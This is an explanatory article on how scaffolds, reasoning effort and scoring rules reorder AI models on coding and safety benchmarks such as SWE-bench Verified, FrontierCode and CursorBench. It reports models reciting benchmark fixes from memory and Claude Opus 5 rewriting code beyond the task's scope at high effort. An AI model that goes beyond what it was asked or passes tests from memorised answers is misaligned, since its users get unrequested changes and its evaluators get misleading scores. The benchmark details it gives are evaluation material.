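Developers can also train a model to depend less on any one scaffold. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's performance held up across scaffolds with different prompts and tools, and attributes this to the variety of tools and formats in its training data. A model like this may rank higher in an unfamiliar scaffold than in a rival's preferred one, because the change lowers the rival's score more.

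## SWE-bench Verified: top entries too close to rank

Changing the scaffold is most likely to reorder models with close scores, and the top scores on SWE-bench Verified are very close. The benchmark has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a GitHub issue that a developer later fixed. The agent receives the issue text and the code from before the fix. In one task, the agent must stop the login code of the web framework Django from querying its database when it has received no username.

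The agent never sees the tests that decide its score. Some fail on the original code and should pass after a correct repair, while others already pass and should continue to pass. A task counts as solved only if all of them pass. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that experienced engineers could complete about 90% of the tasks in under an hour, and that nearly half the tasks come from Django.

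SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of new models. On 1 September 2026 Claude Opus 5 led the table on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page with 97.0%, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new releases. OpenAI, which had selected the 500 tasks in 2024, stopped reporting scores in February 2026. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One test requires a function name that the issue never mentions. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to recite details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory.

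The benchmark is still useful for studying rankings, because its maintainers publish which tasks each submission solved.

### What the top ten have in common

*Coding Agents Have Converged* audits 254 submissions, 134 for Verified and the rest for three related sets of tasks, using results published by 30 July 2026. On Verified, the top two submissions each solved 396 of the 500 tasks (79.2%), and six more came within 14 tasks of them. The submissions date from 2023 to 2025, so the findings describe an older generation of agents than the one that now scores above 90%.

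A task that every system solves, or that none does, can't help to rank them. The audit calls the number of remaining tasks the effective size of the benchmark. It depends on which systems are in the comparison:

| Systems compared | Solved by all | Solved by none | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 86 | 36 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
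| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| All 134 | – | – | 468 |

Nearly every task helps distinguish some of the 134 systems from each other. But the top ten systems all have the same result on 336 of the 500 tasks, which leaves 164 to tell them apart. A standard reliability coefficient falls from 0.994 for all the systems to 0.475 for the top ten.

The 51 tasks that none of the ten solved could be hard or broken. The audit argues that they are mostly hard, because human reviewers had estimated that a third of them would take more than an hour and had rated only 14% as quick fixes, compared with 49% of the 285 tasks that all ten solved. OpenAI's review suggests that they are broken, but a task can be both hard and badly tested. Claude Opus 5 has since solved all but 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 36 of these 51. This shows that those tasks were possible to solve, but not that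 their tests were fair, because a model that has memorized the official fix can pass even an unfair test.

The audit also measures nesting, the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system solved too:

nesting = (tasks both solved) / (tasks the weaker system solved)

Nesting is the share of the weaker system's solved tasks that the stronger system also solved. A value of 1 means that the weaker system solved nothing the stronger one missed. The top two systems are tied at 396 solved tasks each and have 378 in common, so their nesting is 0.955. If each system's successes fell on tasks at random, the expected value would be the stronger system's score, 0.792. Among the 16 systems that solved at least 370 tasks, median nesting is 0.935, compared with 0.774 expected at random.

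Some of that excess is inevitable, because the random baseline treats all tasks as equally hard. In practice, every system tends to solve the easy tasks, even if the systems work in different ways. Nesting therefore shows that the leading systems solve mostly the same tasks, but not that they share a method. It also limits what a user could gain by combining them. The top two together solved 414 tasks, only 18 more than either did alone.

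### Sixty-one disagreements, split 31 to 30

Neighbouring systems in the top thirty differ by a median of one task in their totals, but the median number of tasks that only one of them solved is 61. In a pair with both of these values, the higher-ranked system would have solved 31 tasks that the other missed and missed 30 that the other solved.

McNemar's exact test uses only those 61 tasks. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability that, in that case, the split would be at least as uneven as the one observed. The observed split, 31 to 30, is the most even possible for 61 tasks, so the p-value is 1. A p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 would require a split at least as uneven as 39 to 22, which is a gap of 17 tasks, or 3.4 percentage points.

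None of the 29 pairs of neighbouring systems in the top thirty comes close to a statistically significant difference; the smallest p-value is 0.545. Systems two to five places apart don't differ significantly either.

The audit ran the same test on the other three sets of tasks:

| Set | Tasks | Systems compared | Gap between first and last, in points | Neighbouring pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
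| Verified | 500 | 30 | 8.8 | 0 of 29 |
| Lite | 299 | 30 | 21.1 | 0 of 29 |
| Multimodal | 301 | 12 | 18.3 | 0 of 11 |
| Test | 2,294 | 24 | 52.4 | 14 of 23 |

The Test set results show that McNemar's test can separate systems with neighbouring ranks when the data allow it. Test has more than four times as many tasks as Verified, and its systems' scores range from 0.2% to 52.6%, with a median gap of 42 tasks between neighbours. The larger number of tasks and the spread of scores both make neighbours easier to separate, but this comparison can't show which matters more.

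Other leaderboards have the same problem in a milder form. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, were unresolved. Kotawala counts a pair as resolved only if the benchmark is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size, which is a stricter standard than a p-value below 0.05.

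Adding more tasks of the same kind to Verified would be a very slow way to separate its leaders. Suppose that one system wins b of the disagreements and the other wins c. If those proportions stayed the same, the benchmark would have to grow by a factor of about

k = 1.96² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

If two systems disagree on 54 tasks, split 28 to 26, the benchmark would need to be 52 times larger, or 26,000 tasks, for the difference to be statistically significant. If 60% of the disagreements favoured one system, about 900 tasks would be enough. Adding tasks on which the better system usually wins would therefore help far more than simply adding more tasks.

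Removing the uninformative tasks doesn't help distinguish neighbouring entries either. When the audit rescored the top thirty on only the 209 tasks that some of the top twenty solved and others didn't, the gap between first and last grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. Still, no neighbouring pair differed significantly, because McNemar's test already ignores tasks on which two systems agree.

The newest scores are no easier to rank. In the top ten of Vals AI's table, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models are five tasks or fewer. A gap that small can't be significant at the 0.05 level in the exact test, because even a 5–0 split of the tasks on which two models disagree gives a p-value of 0.0625. The ninth gap, 8 tasks between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, would be significant only if the two models disagreed on 12 tasks or fewer.

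### Two tiers or three

Systems further apart in the top thirty can be distinguished. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differ significantly before correcting for the number of tests, but with so many tests, some of these will be false positives. Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold to account for this, leaves 41 significant pairs.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* turns these results into tiers. The top entry leads the first tier, and each entry below it joins as long as McNemar's test can't separate it from that leader. The first entry that differs significantly starts a new tier and becomes its leader. Without correction, the rule gives three tiers:

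| Tier | Tasks solved | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382–396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362–378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352–359 | 10 |

With Holm's correction there are only two tiers, of 19 and 11 systems. The tier boundaries depend partly on the rule that defines them. The last system in tier 1 solved 382 tasks and the first in tier 2 solved 378. The test can't distinguish these two systems, and it can distinguish only the second from the leader.

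Two systems in the same tier may still differ. In the 31–30 example, the measured difference is 0.2 points, but its 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to +3.3, so either system could be about 3 points better than the other, which would matter to some users. To show that two systems are equivalent, an evaluator would have to decide in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. The audit sets no such limit and doesn't claim equivalence.

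*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same public results using a different method. Huang gave each of the 12 projects equal weight, so that Django no longer dominated the score, and counted a difference between two systems as established only if it was at least 2 points and its interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs in the top ten, 39 failed this test, five passed, and one depended on the weighting. When Huang widened the intervals to allow for making 45 comparisons at once, they all included zero.

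Counting every project equally also changed the leader. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, which had solved two fewer tasks than the joint leaders, came first with 78.0%. One of the joint leaders, Live-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.5, dropped to 76.8%. The intervals around both scores are about 15 points wide, partly because some projects contribute very few tasks, so the new order is no better established than the original.

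### Reruns and stricter tests

The leaderboard generally has one set of results per submission, so the audit can't show which disagreements would recur if the agents repeated the tasks, and many might not. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on all 500 tasks ten times in each of two scaffolds, at two levels of randomness in the model's output. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, while only 2.8 points separate the leaderboard's top eight submissions.

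The best configuration of these models, Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold, solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 49.1% every time. Its results therefore varied between attempts on roughly 135 of the 500 tasks. These models scored lower than the leaderboard's top entries, and stronger agents may be more consistent.

The order also depends on how thorough the tests are. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for 251 of the 500 tasks to catch faulty repairs that had been passing. Four of the top five agents changed rank, and the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.82. An earlier project had strengthened the tests for only 10 tasks, and its correlation was 0.98. The top agents' original scores were so close that their order could change without a large difference in how many faulty repairs each had submitted.

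### Scaffold differences and the leaders' spread

Each submission is a model running in a scaffold, but only 61 of the 134 Verified submissions name a single model in a usable form. *Coding Agents Have Converged* used these 61 to compare the same model's scores in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The median range for models with at least two scaffolds is 15.6 points, compared with a range of 8.8 points across the leaderboard's top thirty entries.

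This contrast slightly exaggerates the scaffold's importance. The top thirty are close together partly because they were selected for high scores, whereas the nine scaffolds include weak early ones. The range across scaffolds also tends to grow with the number of scaffolds. A fairer comparison is with the range between models in the same scaffold, which has a median of 12.0 points.

The audit also tested whether the gap between two scaffolds depends on the model, and found that it did in six of nine cases, with results still significant after Holm's correction. In two of the six, the scaffolds changed order. Agentless and AI/Run, a scaffold from the software company EPAM, swapped places between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap between them shifted by 75.5 tasks, or 15.1 points. AutoCodeRover and AI/Run also swapped places when the model changed, with a shift of 83 tasks. Both shifts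 have corrected p-values below 0.001.

A significant shift doesn't guarantee a true reversal, because one of the two leads could still be small enough to be chance. AI/Run is also hard to rely on because its three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the audit averages, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. That 116-task range is larger than either shift, and a test that only resamples tasks doesn't account for it.

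All of this evidence is observational. Teams chose their own models and scaffolds, tuned them together, put in different amounts of work and submitted at different times. A scaffold may look good with one model because its developers spent months on that pairing. The data therefore can't show how much a given scaffold would add to a given model.

The repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues are a controlled comparison. These are averages over ten runs at each model's recommended randomness setting:

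| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 34.9% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 31.4% | 34.4% |

Devstral-2 leads DeepSWE by 32 points in nano-agent, the researchers' own minimal scaffold, but by only half a point in R2E-Gym, which is well within the variation between runs. DeepSWE's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym, which may explain why it scored 3 points higher there, but not why Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points lower. An evaluator who used only R2E-Gym would have called the two models equal.

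Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%, and that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. These are the largest differences for each model separately, so they don't show that the models' ranking changes. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI's own scores improved significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, computing environment and token limits in February 2026, and the main chart now leaves out earlier results.

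A simple scaffold can produce higher scores than an elaborate one. In Vals AI's table, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. It scored 76.4% in OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% in a scaffold from the company Factory. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. Opus led by 6.0 points when both models used mini-SWE-agent and by 9.4 points when each used its own developer's product.

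### Rewriting the code without changing what it does

A scaffold can also affect how well an agent copes with unfamiliar-looking code. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, took 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. They rewrote the surrounding code to look different but behave the same. Each version combined three of 14 kinds of change, such as renaming variables or swapping the two branches of a condition. Some changes added decoys, such as a do-nothing method whose name comes from the issue. To check that the code still behaved the same, the researchers ran about 43,000 tests from three projects, and then each task's own tests on every version they used.

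Four models, each run in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate was lower on the rewritten versions in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the difference was statistically significant in six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of that drop. In one run, Opus searched the code for a word from the issue and was misled by the decoys.

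Mahmud and colleagues then ranked the models by robustness, meaning how little their success rates fell. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models in mini-SWE-agent, where its success rate fell 0.2 points, and the least robust in OpenCode, where it fell 5.2 points. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus's success rate fell the most of the four in mini-SWE-agent but the least in OpenCode.

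The robustness rankings are uncertain. Qwen's two score drops differ by 5 points, and the standard error of that difference is up to about 3 points, based on a rough calculation from the number of runs. The intervals also cover only variation between runs on these 54 tasks, so a different set of tasks could change the order. There is good evidence that rewriting the code lowers some agents' scores, but weaker evidence that any particular model is the most robust in a given scaffold.

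The ranking by tasks solved hardly changed. In three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, the models kept the same order on the rewritten code. In the fourth (OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro), MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen swapped places, but they had been only 0.2 points apart. A leaderboard based on tasks solved would therefore have shown almost none of the effect, even though the cost of a successful repair on SWE-bench Verified rose in all eight configurations, by as much as 23%.

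## Reasoning effort: when more computation changes the order

A model can also change rank when the tasks and scaffold stay the same and only the reasoning effort changes. More effort usually raises scores, but by different amounts for different models, and on some tests it lowers them.

### What an effort setting controls

An effort setting can affect more than reasoning. According to Vercel, which routes developers' requests to many models, the effort setting on Claude Opus 4.5 affects every type of token, and developers set it separately from the thinking budget.

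The labels don't match between companies, partly because a model can learn its effort levels in training. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which presents a coding model, describes a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that teaches the model all its levels in a single run. CursorBench 4.1, a test of coding agents from the code-editor company Cursor, gives an idea of how much the labels differ. These are average tokens per task:

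| Model | Low | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40,384 | 108,213 | 541,003 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23,673 | 77,196 | 344,890 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 19,497 | 56,162 | 213,070 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 20,673 | 36,562 | 56,572 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5,206 | 16,319 | 40,466 |

At "high", Fable 5.2 used almost seven times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol needed its max setting to use about as many as Fable did at low. The same label can also correspond to very different token use within one product line. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor recorded about 117,000 tokens for Fable 5.1 at max, less than a quarter of Fable 5.2's figure on the next version of the benchmark. Opus 5.5's figure at max hardly changed between the two benchmark versions, so most of the increase probably came from the change of model rather than the change of benchmark.

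With an effort setting, the model determines when to stop. A token budget ends the run after a fixed amount of text, even if the task is unfinished. A time limit can also end a run early, so a slow server can lower a model's score. Repeated attempts each restart the task, and they raise the score only if the evaluator counts the best one.

An evaluation can set reasoning effort, token budget, time limit and number of attempts together. For MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild existing programs, Epoch AI uses high effort where the provider offers the setting, gives each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days, and runs three attempts per task.

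On long tasks, the token budget alone can greatly affect performance. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute ran seven models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. At a fixed budget, each new generation of models still did better than the one before. A comparison that gave only the newer model the larger budget would exaggerate its advantage over the older one.

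### FrontierCode: the best level differs by model

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports its score at the level where it did best (Lu, Pan et al., *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A solution that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others receive a weighted total for quality. One criterion, scope, limits which files the agent may touch and how many lines it may change, so correct code can score zero if the agent also tidies up surrounding code.

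In July 2026 Anthropic published results for version 1.1 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that reports the model's test results. On the 100 hardest tasks, the four models it compared had these best scores:

| Model | Score at its best level |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5% |

Opus 5 did best at medium, the second-lowest of its five effort levels. It also peaked at medium on the full set of 150 tasks, scoring 63.6%. Anthropic says the score declines above high effort because Opus 5 starts making more changes than the task requires. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports an example from Cheng-Yuan Lee, a FrontierCode developer, in which Opus 5 changed a single character at low effort, while at extra high effort it solved the same task but also rewrote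 34 surrounding lines.

Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the task's scope recovered the lost performance on most of these tasks. This is good evidence that Opus 5 could still solve them, and that the scoring rule penalized the way it worked at high effort. The published scores come from runs without the instruction. Cognition's launch note, *Claude Opus 5 is now available in Devin* (2026), says the model prefers targeted fixes to large refactors, which describes its behavior at lower effort levels better than at high effort.

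Anthropic ran most of the other benchmarks in the system card at max effort. If it had used max here too, Opus 5 would have scored below 53.4%. The two leaders were only a tenth of a point apart at their best effort levels, so the choice of level could easily have affected the apparent gap between them. That choice would matter less for Opus 5's 6-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5's results were very different on the 50 hardest tasks of the original version. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's summary of Fable 5's system card, reports that Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every level. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 grew from about 6 points to about 25, but their order never changed. At low effort, however, Fable 5 scored below the older Opus 4.8 at extra high effort (13.4%).

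By October, the best effort level varied widely among models on the leaderboard. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which copies most of its entries from Cognition's data file, lists the best level for 15 models. Six did best at medium, two at high, one at extra high and six at max. Those that peaked at medium included Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol peaked at max. Some of these peaks are probably due to chance, since even a model whose scores barely change with effort will score highest at some level.

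The leaderboard's model comparisons also don't isolate the effect of reasoning effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the models run in different scaffolds, including Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and put more emphasis on thoroughness, which ought to reward some of the extra work models do at higher effort. Cognition's comparison of the two versions gives only one score per model, so we can't tell from it whether scores still fall at the higher effort levels. Among six models with scores on both versions, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra stayed first and second, while Cognition's own SWE-2 dropped from third to last as its score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%.

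### The same models on CursorBench

Cursor tested the same four models at all five levels on CursorBench 3.2:

| Level | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.8% | 62.1% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Medium | 64.3% | 65.2% | 60.0% | 56.1% |
| High | 66.7% | 66.5% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Extra high | 69.3% | 68.4% | 64.5% | 59.4% |
| Max | 70.0% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 62.3% |

On CursorBench, every model, including Opus 5, improves with each increase in reasoning effort. The tasks differ from FrontierCode's in several ways, but the scoring is a likely reason for the different result. Epoch AI describes the CursorBench figure as a correctness score, which would not penalise unrequested improvements as FrontierCode does.

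Opus 5 leads at low, high and extra high effort, and Fable 5 leads at medium and max, but the gap between them never reaches 1 point. Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, and these look like a tie. GPT-5.6 Sol's move past Opus 4.8 is more convincing, because Sol trails by half a point at low effort and leads by 4 to 6 points at every other level. Two of the six model pairs reverse order between low and max effort, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33.

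### Reasoning that leads a model astray

Longer reasoning can itself make a model less accurate. Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks to produce this effect in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In some tasks, a model had to count a few objects in a description full of irrelevant details, and in others it had to make predictions from data with misleading features. Claude models became more distracted by irrelevant material as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distractions but relied too much on how the problem was framed.

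More reasoning harmed the two families differently, so it could in principle change their order. But the researchers designed the tasks to expose these weaknesses, so the results provide little evidence of how often the same thing happens on ordinary benchmarks. Evidence from ordinary benchmarks is also limited. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's 36 effort comparisons showed almost no average change, and GPT-5.2's score on EVMBench's Exploit mode was lower at extra high effort by only two vulnerabilities.

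An early security result was similar. *DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) tested models on network intrusion, spotting malicious messages and websites, finding and fixing vulnerable code, and answering multiple-choice questions. Averaged over five runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first without extended thinking, scoring 81.65, and second with it, scoring 78.40. The best open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 71.81, so Claude ranked above it in both settings.

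Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do no better than non-reasoning models on security tasks. But they count GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions as reasoning models, although these don't reason before answering, so the evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the comparison between the two Claude settings. Scoring may also have contributed to Claude's loss. The overall score is a plain average of the tasks' different measures, and the measure for code repairs gives higher scores to fixes that resemble the developers' own. A correct repair that changes more code can therefore score lower, much as on FrontierCode.

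### Duller reasons for a lower score

Formatting can produce the same pattern. On DRACO, a test of research reports, earlier Claude evaluations graded only the text between two markers. At high effort, models occasionally left the markers out, so complete reports were scored as if they were empty. Anthropic then had the model save its report in a file instead. In control runs, this change recovered the lost points without otherwise affecting the scores.

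Time limits may also affect rankings. CursorBench 4.1 gave agents more time than 4.0 and also changed some of the instruction-following problems. Among the eight models with scores on both versions, scores fell by an average of 2.0 points at low effort but rose by 0.9 at each model's highest level. For all eight, the change was more favorable at the highest level than at low. A longer limit would have this effect if the old one had been cutting off long runs, but the changed problems could also explain it. At "high" effort, Opus 5.5 led Gemini 4 Argon by 3.1 points on version 4.0 and trailed it by 2.0 on 4.1.

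A scaffold that handles long conversations badly can also make a model use many tokens with little benefit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI describes turning on two settings it uses in its own products. One retains the model's earlier reasoning, and the other, compaction, condenses older material to save room. On the public tasks, scores tripled and output tokens fell to a sixth. An evaluator who had seen only the original runs might have concluded that Sol reasoned at length without making progress.

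This complicates the comparison with Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the official test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) says that the organisation had time to run the model only at high effort. The 22-point gap therefore applies only to the configurations tested, and OpenAI's result suggests that Sol could have scored much higher with different settings.

Chance alone explains some drops in score at higher effort. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 44.4% for Opus 5 at extra high effort and 43% at max. The difference is about one task, and Anthropic calls it noise. The gain at lower effort levels was much larger, from 25% at low to 39% at high. The Decoder reported a similar dip alongside Lee's account of unrequested code changes, but that account concerns FrontierCode, a different benchmark.

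### When the curves cross

Plotting a model's score against its cost at each effort level gives a curve, and the curves of two models can cross. CursorBench 4.1 has a clear case in two Claude models:

| Level | Sonnet 5.5 score | Sonnet 5.5 cost per task | Haiku 5.5 score | Haiku 5.5 cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.8% | $0.44 | 27.8% | $0.08 |
| Medium | 34.3% | $0.63 | 34.2% | $0.17 |
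| High | 43.8% | $1.41 | 37.5% | $0.31 |
| Extra high | 49.9% | $3.13 | 45.2% | $0.56 |
| Max | 54.4% | $8.63 | 48.4% | $1.14 |

Sonnet scores higher than Haiku at all five effort levels, though only barely at medium. But a team with an average budget of $1.50 per task would get a better score from Haiku, which reaches 48.4% at max effort for less than that budget, while Sonnet is affordable only up to high effort, where it scores 43.8%. With $9 per task, the team could run Sonnet at max and score 6 points more than with Haiku, which has no higher effort level. Linear interpolation between Sonnet's results suggests that it overtakes Haiku at about $2.70 per task.

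Haiku has the advantage on a small dollar budget, but at about 43,000 tokens per task Sonnet scores 43.8% and Haiku 34.2%. Haiku's advantage comes from its price. At max effort, the two models use almost the same number of tokens, but Haiku's cost less than a seventh as much.

Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 show a weaker version of the same reversal. Fable leads at every effort label, but for budgets between about $4 and $18 per task, the best Opus setting within budget scores higher than the best Fable setting. Opus's lead is never more than 2.5 points, so it is much less secure than Haiku's.

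### Equal labels, costs, tokens or best settings

Comparing models at the same effort label is simple and reflects what a user gets by choosing "high" from a menu. However, it favours models that do more work at that label, whatever the work costs. Most of the leading entries on a coding-agent leaderboard from Kotlin (2026), the programming-language project, use "high", but their average cost per task ranges from $0.08 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in OpenCode to $3.13 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Astra solved 70.7% of the tasks and DeepSeek 67.7%.

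Comparing models at equal cost makes sense for someone with a fixed budget, and it favours models with cheap tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* argues that Opus 5, at its three highest effort levels, beat all other models on CursorBench 3.2 at a given cost. Cursor has already revised several models' results because of price changes.

Comparing models at equal token counts favours those that write less. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, Terminal-Bench's developers found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar pass rates (33.8% and 34.4%), but Fable used more tokens and took fewer actions than Sol. A tight shared cap on tokens would therefore tend to hurt Fable, while a tight cap on actions would tend to hurt Sol. Equal token counts also don't mean equal computation, because a large model does more calculation per token than a small one.

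Some evaluators run every model at maximum effort. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark that does this in one minimal scaffold, for up to 20 hours per task. This favours models that keep improving with more computation over those that peak at lower effort, as Opus 5 did on FrontierCode.

Using each model's best level avoids that penalty and comes closest to measuring what a model can do. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic compares Opus 5.5 at extra high effort with GPT-6 Astra at high, because each scored highest there. This method ignores cost and favours scores that are high by chance. Suppose a model's true score is the same at five levels, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best of the five will be 2.3 points too high on average. With three levels the excess is 1.7 points, and with only one level there is none. That difference would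 be enough to reverse the order of many neighbouring models. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing each model's level on one set of tasks and measuring the score on another.

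## Safety benchmarks: when the scaffold changes the form of the question

Safety benchmarks test behavior such as whether a model relies on stereotypes or agrees with whatever the user believes. Evaluators often run them by sending the model one multiple-choice question at a time, although many products run the same model inside a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study by David Gringras of Harvard University, tested whether the scaffold changes the results. Models seemed much less safe in one scaffold, in large part because it had dropped the answer options from the questions.

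### Six models, four ways of running them

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations, which gave 62,808 answers. The questions came from four sources, each with its own definition of a safe answer:

| Benchmark | Questions | Safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | 800 | The correct option, which is "unknown" when the text doesn't settle the question |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | The true option rather than a common misconception |
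| Sycophancy | 500 | The option that resists the user's stated opinion |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 500 | A refusal for 125 harmful requests, an answer for 375 harmless ones |

On the first two, "safe" simply means correct.

In the direct configuration, the model just answered the question. In the second, it ran in a ReAct loop with a few simple tools, such as a calculator. In the third, another copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model (workers) answered them, and a final call combined their answers.

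Gringras pre-registered the hypotheses. A program scored the multiple-choice answers, and a language model graded the refusals after Gringras removed traces of the scaffold from them. Three of the five directional predictions failed, according to Gringras's summary, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*.

A revision in October 2026 excluded 2,696 answers. Of these, 2,000 had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under test.

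### Tracing a 7.3-point loss

ReAct and the critic each lowered the average safe rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. Scaffolds had already changed capability scores on GAIA by more than that, so a real effect on safety was plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 was a tested model and the main tool for building the testing software, but map-reduce still lowered the safe rate by 5.6 points with that model excluded.

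The average depended on the mix of benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 19 points but raised XSTest and OR-Bench scores by about 8.

Gringras then traced 1,285 calls from 450 questions and found that at most 4% of the workers had received the answer options, so the rest were in effect answering open questions. Only the final call received the original question and its options, and it had to choose a letter using the workers' notes. On an ambiguous BBQ question, for example, a worker would usually not have seen that "unknown" was one of the choices. DeepSeek V3.2's share of biased choices on such questions rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

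To test this explanation, Gringras gave every worker the options, with an instruction to consider them, on a sample of BBQ and TruthfulQA questions. The study's first version, from March, gives these safe rates:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% |
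| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | – |

The last column is the gain from adding the options divided by the original loss. For Opus, that is 12.5 points out of 14.

The missing options also changed the ranking. Llama ranked last of the five when asked directly but second under ordinary map-reduce, because it lost only 5 points while the others lost 14 to 30. With the options restored, it fell to fourth, half a point above DeepSeek. An evaluator who saw only the ordinary map-reduce scores might have concluded that Llama was one of the safer models to use in this scaffold.

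Restoring the options recovered less than half of GPT-5.2's loss and none of Llama's, so splitting up a question probably does some harm of its own. The repair also added an instruction, which may have helped independently. It covered only two of the four benchmarks, so it can't show how much of the overall 7.3 points came from the missing options.

A small comparison with another scaffold supports the same explanation. In LangChain's version of map-reduce, the workers also see the original question. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 4 points with LangChain's version and 28 points with Gringras's.

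### Multiple-choice and open questions

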